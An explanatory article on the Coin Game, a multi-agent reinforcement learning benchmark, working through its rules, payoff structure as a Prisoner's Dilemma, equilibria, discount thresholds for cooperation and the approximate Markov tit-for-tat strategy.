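# The Coin Game in multi-agent reinforcement learning: why self-interested agents take every coin

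## The game, its rules and its origin

The Coin Game is a small grid world in which two software agents, one red and one blue, move around and collect red and blue coins. An agent earns one point for every coin it collects, whatever the colour. If the coin is the other agent's colour, the other agent loses two points. Researchers in multi-agent reinforcement learning, the study of programs that learn by trial and error in a shared environment, use the game to test whether agents that each pursue their own score can learn to cooperate.

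Lerer and Peysakhovich (2017) introduced the Coin Game in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, while both worked at Facebook AI Research. They called it "the Coin game" in the first version of their paper and "Coins" in a later revision, and both names are still in use. *Principal-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes it as a standard benchmark, and *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022), a suite of test environments for multi-agent learning, includes a version of it. More recently, *Learning to cooperate with emergent reputation via multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2026) uses a version on a five-by-five board. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) used the game in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, where it was the only one of their five test games in which agents move around a board.

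### The rules of 2017

The board is a five-by-five grid. At each step, each agent moves up, down, left or right; there is no action for standing still. The board never holds more than one coin. When there is no coin, one appears with probability 0.1 at each step, on a random square and in a random colour, so the agents wait about ten steps for the next one. An agent picks up a coin by moving onto its square. After each step the game continues with probability 0.998, so games last 500 steps on average and no agent can know which step will be the last.

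A coin of the collector's own colour is an *own coin*, and a coin of the other agent's colour is a *mismatched coin*. An agent that collects only own coins follows a *selective* policy, and an agent that collects every coin follows a *greedy* one. Lerer and Peysakhovich call these policies "pro-social" and "selfish", respectively.

Suppose two greedy agents start in opposite corners, Red at the bottom left and Blue at the top right. A red coin appears two squares from Red. Red moves right, then up, and takes it, making the score Red 1, Blue 0. Both agents wander until a blue coin appears, one square from Red and four from Blue. Red reaches it first, so Red now has 2 points and Blue has −2. The third coin is red and the fourth is blue, and both appear next to Blue. The table shows the running score alongside that of two selective agents for the same four coins.

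| Coin | Greedy pair: collector | Red | Blue | Selective pair: collector | Red | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, red | Red | 1 | 0 | Red | 1 | 0 |
| 2, blue | Red | 2 | −2 | Blue | 1 | 1 |
| 3, red | Blue | 0 | −1 | Red | 2 | 1 |
| 4, blue | Blue | 0 | 0 | Blue | 2 | 2 |

Every pickup by the greedy pair immediately earned the collector a point, but after four pickups both agents are back at zero. The selective agents have two points each. They had to walk further, because a coin stays in place until its owner arrives and no new coin can appear in the meantime. The extra walking seems to make very little difference in practice, since Lerer and Peysakhovich found that selective and greedy pairs collected almost the same number of coins per game.

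### Why Lerer and Peysakhovich built it

By 2017, deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network does the learning, had become famous for its results in three kinds of game: single-player games, such as Atari video games; zero-sum games, such as Go, where one side's gain is the other's loss; and games where the players win or lose together. None of these games lets a player gain at the expense of a partner it would do better to work with. A large literature covered that temptation, but nearly all of it dealt with one very simple game, the Prisoner's Dilemma.

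In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets the reward R, and if both defect, each gets the punishment P. If only one defects, the defector gets the temptation payoff T and the cooperator gets the sucker's payoff S. Because T > R > P > S, each player gets a higher payoff by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. In the Coin Game, when one agent takes every coin and the other leaves its opponent's coins alone, the first agent's payoff corresponds to T and the second's to S.

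When the same two players meet repeatedly, cooperation becomes possible. A famous way to sustain it is tit-for-tat, in which a player cooperates first and then copies the partner's last move. Lerer and Peysakhovich wanted an agent that could do the same in a richer environment by starting out cooperative, responding when its partner cheats, and returning to cooperation once the partner does.

Tit-for-tat is difficult to apply in the Coin Game because no single action counts as cooperation. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, one of the two actions is cooperation, so a player can simply copy the partner's last move. The actions in the Coin Game are up, down, left and right. A step to the left may take Red towards its own coin, towards Blue's coin or towards neither, so copying it would be pointless. Cooperation is a pattern of movement over many steps, which an agent has to learn to produce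 and has to recognise in its partner if it wants to reciprocate. Lerer and Peysakhovich summarised the intended arrangement as "I won't touch your coins if you don't touch mine." *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017), which took up the game within months, described it as a higher-dimensional alternative to the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, with actions that take several steps.

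Earlier in 2017, Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues had argued in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* that cooperativeness is a property of policies, not single actions, that it comes in degrees, and that real players can watch what the other is starting to do and react. In Gathering, one of their games, two players collect apples and can temporarily knock each other out of play with a beam. To decide who is cooperating, the researcher has to count beam shots and choose a threshold. Cooperation is easier to identify in the Coin Game because each mismatched pickup does a fixed amount of harm to a known victim. But the Coin Game is less realistic in one respect that Leibo and colleagues cared about. Real players rarely see everything, whereas both agents in the Coin Game see the whole board, as *Consequentialist conditional cooperation in social dilemmas with imperfect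 information* (2017) notes.

### The concepts behind the game

In *reinforcement learning*, an agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts so that actions that led to more reward become more likely. Red is not told what a coin is. It begins by moving more or less at random, lands on a coin by chance, receives a point, and over many games learns to head for coins. Lerer and Peysakhovich trained their agents for 40,000 games.

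An agent's *policy* is the rule it uses to choose an action based on what it observes. In the 2017 experiments, the policy was a neural network that took the board as input and output a probability for each of the four moves. "Greedy" and "selective" describe policies. When a blue coin is next to Red, a greedy Red will probably step onto it while a selective Red goes elsewhere.

The *return* is the total reward an agent collects over a game, usually with *discounting*, so that later rewards count for less. With the 2017 discount rate of 0.98 per step, a coin ten steps away is worth about 0.82 of a point now, and a coin 34 steps away about half a point. Red's return includes the two points it loses whenever Blue takes a red coin, but not the points Blue loses when Red takes a blue one.

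A *Markov game* is played over many steps, and its state changes with the actions of all agents. *A review of cooperation in multi-agent learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) defines it by its states, the actions open to each agent, a rule giving the probability of each next state, and a reward function for each agent. The state of the Coin Game consists of the positions of the two agents and the position and colour of the coin, if there is one, but does not include who took the last coin. There are at most 25 × 25 × 51, or 31,875, states.

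A *social dilemma* is a situation in which each party gains by a choice that leaves all worse off when all make it. Leibo and colleagues give a test in terms of the four payoffs. Mutual cooperation must beat mutual defection (R > P), it must beat being exploited (R > S), and it must beat taking turns at exploiting each other (2R > T + S). In addition there must be a motive to defect: either greed (T > R) or fear (P > S). For a Markov game, the payoffs are the long-run returns that cooperative and defecting policies earn against each other. Lerer and Peysakhovich ran a tournament between trained agents that supplies the numbers for the Coin Game:

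| Payoff | Red's policy | Blue's policy | Red's average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temptation T | greedy | selective | 109 |
| Reward R | selective | selective | 68 |
| Punishment P | greedy | greedy | 2 |
| Sucker's payoff S | selective | greedy | −56 |

The figures meet every condition of the test. Twice 68 is 136, far above 109 − 56 = 53, and greed and fear are both present, so the payoffs are ordered as in the Prisoner's Dilemma. However, the table compares only two kinds of policy, and a Markov game allows many others, including policies that take some mismatched coins and leave the rest.

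A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of policies in which no player can gain by changing only its own policy. If the two policies in the table were the only ones available, two greedy agents would be in equilibrium, because Red would fall from 2 points to −56 if it alone became selective. Two selective agents would not be in equilibrium, because Red could rise from 68 points to 109 by becoming greedy. Policies that remember and respond to what the other agent did can change this.

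*Self-play* means training or testing an agent against a copy of itself or of its own type. Lerer and Peysakhovich trained both their greedy and their selective agents this way, with Red and Blue learning together from games against each other.

A *naive learner* is an agent that improves its own return while treating the other agent as a fixed part of the environment. As Foerster and colleagues describe it, Red works out which small change to its own policy would raise its own return if Blue kept behaving the same way, makes that change, and repeats. Blue does the same. Neither takes into account that the other is also learning. *Learning to model other minds* (2017), OpenAI's plain-language account of the same work, compares this to living among trees, because a naive learner treats other learners as part of the landscape.

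### The puzzle

Both agents would score more if they left each other's coins alone, but agents trained on their own score don't learn to do this. When Lerer and Peysakhovich rewarded each agent only for its own points, the pairs ended up collecting coins of every colour, and their two scores added up to roughly zero. When they instead rewarded each agent for the sum of both scores, the same kind of network on the same board learned to pick up only its own coins, so the selective policy is not too hard to learn.

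The result also appears in experiments with different setups. *Consequentialist conditional cooperation in social dilemmas with imperfect information* reports the same split between selfish and pro-social agents on an eight-by-eight board. McKee, Bai and Fiske (2022), in *Warmth and Competence in Human-Agent Cooperation*, used rooms of 10 to 15 squares a side, a neural network with a memory of earlier steps, and 50 million steps of training. Their selfish agents quickly became good at collecting coins but never learned to leave the mismatched ones, so the joint score stayed around zero throughout training.

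Lerer and Peysakhovich thought that a person looking at the board would immediately see the problem and the deal that solves it. They offered two explanations for why the learners fail. First, a selfish agent will hold back now only if taking the coin has consequences later, and an agent that sees only the current board cannot tell whether its partner has been stealing, so it cannot punish theft. Second, even if the agents could remember, and mutual restraint were an equilibrium, taking everything might be an equilibrium too, and ordinary reinforcement learning is not guaranteed to find the better of the two.

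## What each pickup pays and who bears the penalty

A single pickup by Red changes the scores as follows:

| Red picks up | Red's score | Blue's score | Joint score |
|---|---|---|---|
| a red coin | +1 | 0 | +1 |
| a blue coin | +1 | −2 | −1 |

Red's column is the same in both rows, so an agent that learns only from its own reward has no reason to treat the two colours differently at the moment of pickup. The penalty falls on the other player, which economists call an externality. McKee and colleagues had people play with trained agents for 10 cents a point, so a participant earned 10 cents for any coin and lost 20 cents whenever an agent took a coin of the participant's colour.

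The joint score rises by one point when an agent picks up its own coin and falls by one when it picks up a mismatched coin, so a game's joint score is the number of own pickups minus the number of mismatched pickups. Greedy pairs end up near zero because they pick up about as many mismatched coins as own coins. In Lerer and Peysakhovich's tournament, greedy agents averaged 2 points each, or 4 per pair. If those pairs collected about 136 coins a game, as the selective pairs did, roughly 70 were own coins and 66 were mismatched.

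### What a larger or smaller penalty would do

Suppose the owner loses *p* points instead of 2. A mismatched pickup then changes the joint score by 1 − *p*. If *p* is greater than 1, the pair is worse off than if nobody had taken the coin. If *p* is 1, the pickup only moves a point from the owner to the taker. If *p* is between 0 and 1, the pickup raises the joint score, but by less than the full point the pair would gain if the owner collected the coin.

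The taker receives 1 point in every case. If *p* were 100, Red would still earn 1 point for stepping on a blue coin, and Blue would lose 100. A larger penalty therefore does more harm to the other agent without reducing the taker's incentive. The taker's payoff changes only if the rules penalize the taker, as they do in some later versions of the game.

Lerer and Peysakhovich used the same two numbers in a second test, a modified version of the Atari game Pong in which a player gains 1 point for scoring and the opponent loses 2. Every goal works like a mismatched pickup, so the pair does best when nobody scores, and agents trained on the joint score learned to hit the ball gently back and forth. When a selfish agent played a cooperative one, it averaged 13 points and the cooperative agent averaged −26, consistent with the selfish agent scoring 13 times and the cooperative one never scoring.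 In the Coin Game, a cooperative agent can still earn points by taking coins of its own color, which doesn't hurt the other player.

In two of their three studies with people, McKee and colleagues added 2 points to both players' payoffs for every pickup, because people react more strongly to losses than to gains of the same size. Collecting one's own coin then gave the collector 3 points and the other player 2, while collecting a mismatched coin gave them 3 and 0. They argue that an equal shift preserves the dilemma, which is true as long as somebody eventually picks up every coin, since an own pickup still brings the pair 2 points more than a mismatched one (5 against 3). But compared with leaving the coin on the board, a mismatched pickup now adds 3 points to the joint score, whereas under the usual rules it removes 1. If the owner is too far away to reach a coin before the game ends, the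 pair now scores more if the other player takes it.

### A model with one coin per round

The reward an agent gets from a policy also depends on the other agent's policy, and a simple model is enough to calculate it. In each round, one coin appears, red or blue with equal probability. Both agents always go for coins of their own colour. A greedy agent also goes for the other agent's coins, while a selective agent leaves them alone. If both go for the same coin, each has a one-half chance of getting it. One of the agents always collects the coin, and distance has no effect.

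If both agents are selective, Red collects the red coins and Blue the blue ones. Each scores a point in half the rounds, for an average of 0.5 points per round.

If both agents are greedy, they contest every coin, and Red faces four equally likely outcomes. Red takes a red coin (+1), Red takes a blue coin (+1), Blue takes a red coin (−2) or Blue takes a blue coin (0). Red's average reward per coin is zero, and so is Blue's.

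If Red is greedy and Blue selective, Red takes every red coin unopposed, for an average of 0.5 points a round. It also takes half of the blue coins, which raises its average to 0.75. Blue gains 1 point in the quarter of rounds when it takes a blue coin and loses 2 in the quarter when Red does, so it averages 0.25 − 0.5 = −0.25.

| Average per round (Red, Blue) | Blue selective | Blue greedy |
|---|---|---|
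| **Red selective** | 0.5, 0.5 | −0.25, 0.75 |
| **Red greedy** | 0.75, −0.25 | 0, 0 |

In Prisoner's Dilemma notation, the payoffs are T = 0.75, R = 0.5, P = 0 and S = −0.25. They satisfy both T > R > P > S and 2R > T + S (1 > 0.5), so mutual restraint gives a higher total payoff than taking turns exploiting each other.

In the table, Red gains 0.25 by switching from selective to greedy, whether Blue is selective (0.5 to 0.75) or greedy (−0.25 to 0), and Blue loses 0.75 in both cases. Many Prisoner's Dilemmas lack this regularity. With the familiar payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a player gains 2 by defecting on a cooperator but only 1 by defecting on a defector.

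The gains are constant, so one formula covers every case, including agents that only sometimes take mismatched coins. Let *x*₁ be the probability that Red goes for a blue coin when one appears, and *x*₂ the probability that Blue goes for a red one.

- When the coin is red, Red gets +1 if Blue stays away. If Blue competes, Red averages half of +1 and half of −2, which is −0.5. Red's expected payoff from a red coin is therefore 1 − 1.5*x*₂.
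- When the coin is blue, Red gets a point only if it goes for the coin and wins, so its expected payoff is 0.5*x*₁.

Each colour comes up half of the time, so Red's average per round is

V₁ = 0.5 + 0.25*x*₁ − 0.75*x*₂

and Blue's is the same with *x*₁ and *x*₂ exchanged. Red controls only *x*₁, and raising it always helps, whatever Blue does. The term that hurts Red is three times as large, but it depends on Blue. Within a single round Red therefore has no reason to hold back. (Repeated play between agents that remember what happened is another matter.) The sum of the two scores is 1 − 0.5(*x*₁ + *x*₂), so each agent that goes from fully selective to fully greedy costs the pair half a point per coin.

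With a general penalty *p*, the formula becomes V₁ = 0.5 + 0.25*x*₁ − 0.25(1 + *p*)*x*₂. The penalty appears only in the *x*₂ term, so the penalty an agent receives depends only on the other agent's behaviour. The model is a Prisoner's Dilemma for any *p* above zero. Even when *p* is below 1 and a single theft adds to the joint score, it adds less than the full point the pair would have gained if the coin had gone to its owner.

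In a donation game, each player can give up a fixed amount so that the other gains a larger fixed amount. *Learning to cooperate with emergent reputation via multi-agent reinforcement learning* uses one alongside the Coin Game, and the per-coin model has the same form: an agent that leaves the other's coins alone gives up 0.25 a round, and its partner gains 0.75. In the Prisoner's Dilemma that Foerster and colleagues used for comparison, with payoffs of 0, −1, −2 and −3, a player who cooperates gives up 1 and its partner gains 2. The partner's gain is three times the agent's loss in the Coin Game, compared with twice in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but selfish learners still take each other's coins.

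### A published derivation with two different numbers

Altmann, Phan and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards*, worked out the same four payoffs to show that the Coin Game is a Prisoner's Dilemma. They too assume that an agent picks up a coin at every step. Two of their results match the model above and two are twice as large:

| Payoff | Altmann and colleagues | Per-coin model |
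|---|---|---|
| Temptation T | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| Reward R | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Punishment P | 0 | 0 |
| Sucker's payoff S | −0.5 | −0.25 |

The difference arises because their calculations of R and P include the one-half chance of each colour, but those of T and S leave it out. For T, they give the greedy agent its own coin "100% of the time" and the other agent's coin half of the time, which makes 1 + 0.5 = 1.5. But each colour appears in only half of the rounds, so the sum should be halved to 0.75. The printed T is impossible, because with one coin per round and one point per coin, no agent can average more than 1. The printed T and S would be correct if every round offered one coin of each colour, but R would then be 1.

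The printed payoffs are still in the right order, 1.5 > 0.5 > 0 > −0.5. Altmann and colleagues need only that order for their argument, which concerns a method that swaps the payoffs of exploiter and exploited, and their experiments use the game itself, so the error affects neither. It does affect the further condition they state for repeated dilemmas, 2R > T + S. With the printed numbers, both sides equal 1, so two agents could do as well by taking turns exploiting each other as by leaving each other's coins alone. With the corrected numbers, taking turns earns each agent 0.25 per round, half of what restraint earns.

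### How closely the real game follows the model

Lerer and Peysakhovich's tournament allows a rough test of the model. Their selective agents scored 68 each, which means they collected 68 coins of each colour. Over 136 coins, the model predicts 102 points for a greedy agent and −34 for its selective opponent. The measured scores were 109 and −56.

The assumption that each contested coin is a 50-50 toss explains the gap. If the greedy agent instead won 61% of the contests for its partner's coins, it would collect its own 68 coins and about 41 of the partner's, for 109 points. The partner would keep about 27 coins and lose 2 points for each of the 41 taken, for a total of about −56. This single change fits both scores. The contests were probably uneven because the selective agents had trained only with partners that learned to leave their coins alone, and so had little practice at racing for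 them.

The ratio of harm to gain is the same whoever wins the races. An agent that takes its partner's coin gains 1 point and leaves the partner 3 points worse off, because the partner loses 2 points and misses the 1 it would have earned. In the tournament, when paired with a selective partner, a greedy agent scored 41 points more than a selective agent did, and the partner scored 124 less, a ratio of almost exactly three to one.

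Implementations also treat ties differently. In the model, a contested red coin is worth −0.5 to Red and +0.5 to Blue on average. In *JaxMARL* (2023), a library of multi-agent environments, two agents that arrive together both collect the coin, so Blue gets +1 and Red gets +1 and −2, a net loss of 1. Each agent's payoff is twice as large as in the model, but the joint score is zero under either rule.

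Assuming that somebody always collects the coin ignores one advantage of greed, which is speed. Phan (2021), in *Searching with Opponent-Awareness*, tested agents that simulate how the game might continue before each move, on a three-by-three board with games of 50 steps. A new coin appeared only after an agent picked up the last one, so waiting for a coin's owner left time to collect fewer coins. When the agents that accounted for each other's learning ran more simulations per move, a smaller share of the coins they picked up were their own, but their joint score rose. Phan attributes this to the trade-off between waiting for one's own coin and making the next one appear.

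That trade-off justifies taking the other agent's coin only if the time saved earns the pair more than 2 extra points from later coins, because replacing a matched pickup with a mismatched one lowers the pair's combined score by 2 points. This is hard when a coin's owner is rarely more than a few steps away. It is harder still under the 2017 rules, because the agents wait about ten steps for the next coin after every pickup anyway.

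### Why a selfish agent guards its own coins first

A selfish agent can ignore the penalties it causes, but not the ones it suffers. If Blue is about to take a red coin and Red gets there first, Red earns 1 point instead of losing 2, a difference of 3. If Red beats Blue to a blue coin, Red earns 1 point instead of 0, a difference of 1. For a penalty of *p* points, beating the other agent to a coin is worth 1 + *p* if the coin is the agent's own color, and 1 if it is the other agent's.

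Red rarely has to choose between a red coin and a blue one when the board holds one coin at a time, but it does in versions that put out one of each colour together, such as the one Lee and colleagues used. Suppose Red and Blue are both greedy, each is equally close to both coins, and each can reach one before the other agent does. If each takes the coin of its own colour, both end up with 1 point. If each takes the other's coin, both gain 1 point and lose 2, which leaves them at −1. Red therefore has a selfish reason to take the red coin, because Blue can then no longer take it and trigger Red's 2-point penalty.

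Red plans to collect both coins if it can. Whether guarding comes first depends on its partner, Blue. Let *r* be the probability that Blue takes the red coin while Red is collecting the blue one, and *b* the probability that Blue takes the blue coin while Red is collecting the red one.

- If Red starts with its own coin, it has 1 point for certain and then gets the blue coin with probability 1 − *b*. The expected total is 2 − *b*.
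- If Red starts with the blue coin, it has 1 point for certain, then gets the red coin with probability 1 − *r* and loses 2 points with probability *r*. The expected total is 2 − 3*r*.

Ignoring distance and discounting, Red should take its own coin first whenever 3*r* is greater than *b*. This condition is easily met against a greedy Blue, which is about as likely to take one coin as the other. Against a selective Blue, *r* is zero. The red coin will still be there later, so a selfish Red does better to take the blue coin first.

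Guarding its own coins also helped a greedy agent in the tournament. Against a greedy partner, a greedy agent scored 58 points more than a selective one (2 instead of −56), while against a selective partner the advantage was only 41. With 68 coins of each colour and even contests, about 34 of those 58 points would come from taking the partner's coins. Another 22 would come from defence, because the greedy agent lost about half of its own coins, compared with 61% for the selective agent. Each of the seven or so coins it saved was worth 3 points.

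## Why taking everything is an equilibrium, and when restraint can be one

In the per-coin model, going for blue coins gives Red an average of 0.25 more points per round, whatever Blue does. So if Blue will stay greedy, Red's best response is to be greedy too. The same is true for Blue if Red will stay greedy, so both being greedy is a Nash equilibrium.

Memory makes no difference if Blue takes every coin no matter what Red does. Red could leave blue coins alone for a hundred rounds to encourage cooperation, but Blue would still take red coins, and Red would give up 0.25 points in each round.

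Two selective agents are not in equilibrium if their restraint is unconditional. If Blue leaves red coins alone whatever happens, Red gains the same 0.25 by turning greedy, and Blue never retaliates. The same logic applies in *Melting Pot 2.0*, which includes test scenarios with scripted partners. An agent scores most by taking everything when its partner always does so. Another scripted partner turns greedy for 100 steps after a single mismatched pickup, so an agent scores most by cooperating with it.

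No formula gives the best response on the real board. Lerer and Peysakhovich argue that if selfish training converges, the resulting pair of greedy policies is an equilibrium, up to the errors of the neural networks. Convergence is good evidence of an equilibrium but not proof, since a network that has stopped improving may have missed a better policy that is very different from its current one.

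### What makes the game a social dilemma

Lerer and Peysakhovich call a pair of policies cooperative if it maximises the sum of the two agents' returns, and they call a game a social dilemma if no cooperative pair is an equilibrium. The Coin Game is a social dilemma because each agent in a cooperative pair collects only its own coins, and either agent can then gain by turning greedy.

Under this definition, the Coin Game can be a social dilemma and still have equilibria in which nobody takes a mismatched coin. An agent could collect only its own coins until its partner steals one, then turn greedy. Two such agents would never steal, so they would earn exactly what two selective agents earn. They don't count as cooperative under the definition, because turning greedy after a theft lowers the joint score from then on. But they may well be in equilibrium, because the threat of retaliation removes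 the profit from stealing.

Other definitions make this point less clear. In *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping*, Duque, Ciuca and colleagues (2026) first define a social dilemma as a game in which the best joint outcome is better than the Nash equilibrium and each player has some incentive to defect. They acknowledge that this assumes there is only one equilibrium. For games played over many steps, they instead use the *price of anarchy*, the highest possible joint return divided by the joint return of the worst equilibrium. A ratio above 1 indicates a dilemma. If mutual greed is the worst equilibrium of the Coin Game, the scores from the 2017 tournament give a ratio of 136 to 4, or 34. In the per-coin model, two greedy agents earn exactly zero, so the ratio has no finite value. The ratio measures how bad the worst equilibrium is, so a game with a very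 high ratio can also have excellent equilibria.

### More than one equilibrium

Mutual greed is the only Nash equilibrium in a single round of the per-coin model, where greed is always the better choice. People often call it "the Nash equilibrium" of the Coin Game, but a long game between agents that remember has others. Foerster and colleagues make the same distinction for the Prisoner's Dilemma, which has one equilibrium when played once and infinitely many when repeated without end.

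The general result is called the *folk theorem*. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) gives a version for players who see each other's actions. It applies to any pair of average payoffs that the players could produce together, as long as each player gets more than the other could force it down to. If the players care enough about the future, some equilibrium of the repeated game has those payoffs.

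In the per-coin model, Blue can hurt Red most by being greedy, and Red can still average zero by being greedy in return. Any achievable pair of averages that are both above zero is therefore an equilibrium outcome if the agents are patient enough. Mutual restraint, which gives each agent 0.5, is one such outcome, but others are very lopsided. For example, if Red goes for three out of every five blue coins while Blue leaves all the red ones alone, Red averages 0.65 and Blue 0.05. Blue has a reason to accept this if taking a red coin would lead to mutual greed, where it would average zero.

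Reporting only that the agents reached an equilibrium is therefore a weak description of an experiment. Garrido-Merchán points out that the informative question is which equilibrium a learning method reaches.

### Why an agent needs memory to reciprocate

Red can make theft unprofitable only by behaving differently after a theft. Suppose Red is in the middle of the board, Blue is in a corner and a blue coin has just appeared beside Red. Blue may have taken the last three red coins or none of them. The board looks the same either way, so a Red that sees only the current board must choose its move with the same probabilities in both cases. It therefore can't retaliate against Blue's thefts or reward its restraint.

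According to Garrido-Merchán, this limit applies to repeated games in general: if the policies ignore history, every equilibrium repeats an equilibrium of the single round, but one bit of memory can be enough to sustain cooperation. In the Coin Game, that bit could record whether Blue has ever taken a red coin.

Foerster and colleagues' agents stored this information in recurrent neural networks, which carry an internal state from step to step and can learn what to keep in it. A designer can also give the agent a running total of its partner's offences. *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (2023) separates memory of the current game from memory that lasts across games. An agent needs the first to reward or punish what its partner has done, and the second helps it influence how the partner learns.

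Memory also complicates comparisons between learning methods. If one method uses a recurrent network and another uses a network whose only input is the current board, agents trained with the first may cooperate more simply because the second network cannot represent a policy that reciprocates.

### The effect of a known last step

The threat of retaliation can deter an agent only if more coins may follow. Suppose both agents know the game will end after 100 coins. Neither can be punished for taking the last coin, so both go for it. Both can predict this, so what happens with coin 99 cannot affect coin 100, and both go for coin 99 as well. The same reasoning applies to coin 98 and all the way back to the first. Game theorists call this argument *backward induction*. It applies whenever the single round has only one equilibrium, as in the per-coin model.

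The 2017 rules avoid the problem by ending the game at random, which works like additional discounting. A discount factor of 0.98 combined with a continuation probability of 0.998 per step gives an effective discount factor of about 0.978.

Lerer and Peysakhovich trained their agents on games of random length but used fixed-length games in their tournament to make the scores comparable. The agents could not learn to exploit the fixed ending, because their training was already over and their input showed the board but not the current step. An agent that trains on fixed-length games and can count steps might learn to start stealing near the end.

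### How much the future has to matter

The per-coin model makes it easy to calculate how patient the agents need to be. Let γ be the discount per coin, so that a point earned from the next coin is worth γ points now. Suppose both agents play *Grim Trigger*, or Grim, which means they start out selective and turn greedy for good as soon as either goes for a mismatched coin.

If Red stays selective, it averages 0.5 points per coin forever, which is worth 0.5/(1 − γ) in total. If it turns greedy, it averages 0.75 on the current coin and zero on all later ones. Restraint is at least as good when

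0.5/(1 − γ) ≥ 0.75, or γ ≥ 1/3.

This agrees with the general formula in Garrido-Merchán, (T − R)/(T − P), which gives 0.25/0.75. It also agrees with *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which studied reinforcement learning in a donation game where a player who cooperates loses *c* and its partner gains *b*. The paper found that the discount must exceed *c*/*b* for Grim to be stable. In the per-coin model, *c* is 0.25 and *b* is 0.75.

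Experimenters set the discount per step, so the discount per coin depends on how many steps pass between coins. Foerster and colleagues used a discount of 0.96 per step, which compounds to 1/3 after about 27 steps. The original experiments used 0.98, which takes about 54 steps to reach 1/3.

This calculation is idealised. It assumes fair races, certain detection and permanent retaliation, and that Red chooses its policy before it knows the colour of the next coin. During play, Red has a stronger temptation to defect, because it can be selective until a blue coin appears. Going for that coin earns Red 0.5 points on average right away, so the threat of retaliation has to outweigh 0.5 instead of 0.25, which requires a discount factor of at least 1/2. If Blue retaliates only when Red gets the coin, Red faces no retaliation if it loses the race. The threat must then outweigh the full point Red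 gains by winning, which raises the minimum discount factor to 2/3.

| Situation | Minimum discount per coin | Longest gap at 0.98 per step | Longest gap at 0.96 per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red chooses before it sees the colour | 1/3 | 54 steps | 27 steps |
| Red sees a blue coin, and Blue punishes any attempt | 1/2 | 34 steps | 17 steps |
| Red sees a blue coin, and Blue punishes only a successful theft | 2/3 | 20 steps | 10 steps |

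Under the 2017 rules, a coin takes about ten steps to appear, and its owner needs roughly three more to reach it. Over 13 steps, a discount of 0.98 shrinks to 0.77, which is high enough to sustain restraint in all three situations. A discount of 0.96 would shrink to 0.59, which is too low in the last one. In the version that Foerster and colleagues used, the next coin appears without the ten-step wait, so the gaps are much shorter. By this estimate, the discounts in both experiments were high enough for restraint to be an equilibrium, so they don't explain why selfish learners take everything.

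Milder strategies than permanent retaliation can also sustain restraint, each with its own threshold. For tit-for-tat in the per-coin model, the threshold is again 1/3. (In a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, Garrido-Merchán finds that tit-for-tat needs 2/3 and Grim only 1/2.) Win-stay, lose-shift cooperates if both players did the same thing in the last round and defects otherwise, so after a theft both players defect for one round and then return to cooperation. Its threshold is *c*/(*b* − *c*), or 1/2 in the per-coin model.

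Foerster and colleagues list two players using tit-for-tat as an equilibrium, while Lerer and Peysakhovich write that it isn't one, because the best response to tit-for-tat is to always cooperate. The disagreement comes from what happens after a mistake. As long as nobody defects, a tit-for-tat player and an unconditional cooperator behave identically, so neither player gains by switching and the pair meets the usual definition of a Nash equilibrium. After one accidental defection, two tit-for-tat players take turns retaliating, and a patient player would do better not to retaliate.

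Learning agents constantly make such mistakes because they try random actions. Tit-for-tat is therefore not a stable result of learning in the model of Geng and colleagues. Grim is also fragile when agents explore, whereas the simulated agents in that model reliably learned win-stay, lose-shift. Those agents played a simple matrix game and could see both players' last moves, which is much easier than working out what a partner is doing on a grid.

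### Approximate Markov tit-for-tat

Lerer and Peysakhovich adapted tit-for-tat to the Coin Game with *approximate Markov tit-for-tat* (amTFT), in which the agent switches between two policies it has learned in advance, one selective and one greedy.

The selective policy comes from summed-reward training, in which each agent's reward is the sum of both scores. Red then loses a point by taking a blue coin, so it learns to avoid blue coins. Because the agents share a reward, they are equivalent to a single controller moving both pieces, and the usual convergence guarantees of single-agent reinforcement learning apply. Selfish self-play, which produces the greedy policy, has no such guarantee in general, but it worked in the Coin Game, where Lerer and Peysakhovich ran the training 100 times.

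Summed rewards do not always work so well. Duque and colleagues tried them in a simulation of companies and investors facing climate risk. With more than two of each, the agents stopped finding the policies that were best for the group. The researchers suspect that an agent in a larger group has trouble telling how much its own actions contributed to the total.

During a game, an amTFT agent playing Red does the following:

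1. **It starts with the selective policy.** It also keeps a running total of what Blue has gained by deviating, which starts at zero.
2. **It compares Blue's move with the selective policy.** If Blue does what the selective policy would have done, nothing is added to the total.
3. **If the moves differ, it estimates Blue's gain.** Red simulates two sets of continuations from the current position. In one set, Blue makes the move it actually made. In the other, it makes the selective move. Both agents play selectively from then on. The difference in Blue's average reward is Blue's gain from the deviation, which Lerer and Peysakhovich call the debit.
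4. **It adds the debit to the total.** While the total stays below a threshold, Red remains selective.
5. **Once the total passes the threshold, it retaliates.** Red uses further simulations to find a number of steps, *k*, for which mutual greed would cost Blue more than it gained. It then plays the greedy policy for *k* steps.
6. **It returns to the selective policy.** Red resets the total to zero and starts again, whatever Blue did during the punishment.

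Suppose a red coin is two squares from Blue, and Blue steps towards it when the selective policy would have moved away. In the simulations, Blue turns back on its next move, so it gains nothing and the debit is about zero. If Blue instead goes on to step onto the coin, one set of simulations includes a stolen coin and the other doesn't, so the debit for that move is about one point. An amTFT agent therefore reacts to thefts but not to attempts, as in the last row of the table above.

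In the per-coin model, the punishment for a single theft has to last four coins, or around 50 steps at 13 steps per coin. For each coin's worth of mutual greed, Blue loses the 0.5 points it would have averaged under mutual restraint. With a discount of 0.77 per coin, the losses over the first four coins are about 0.38, 0.30, 0.23 and 0.17 points. They add up to 1.08, just over the one point Blue gained from the theft.

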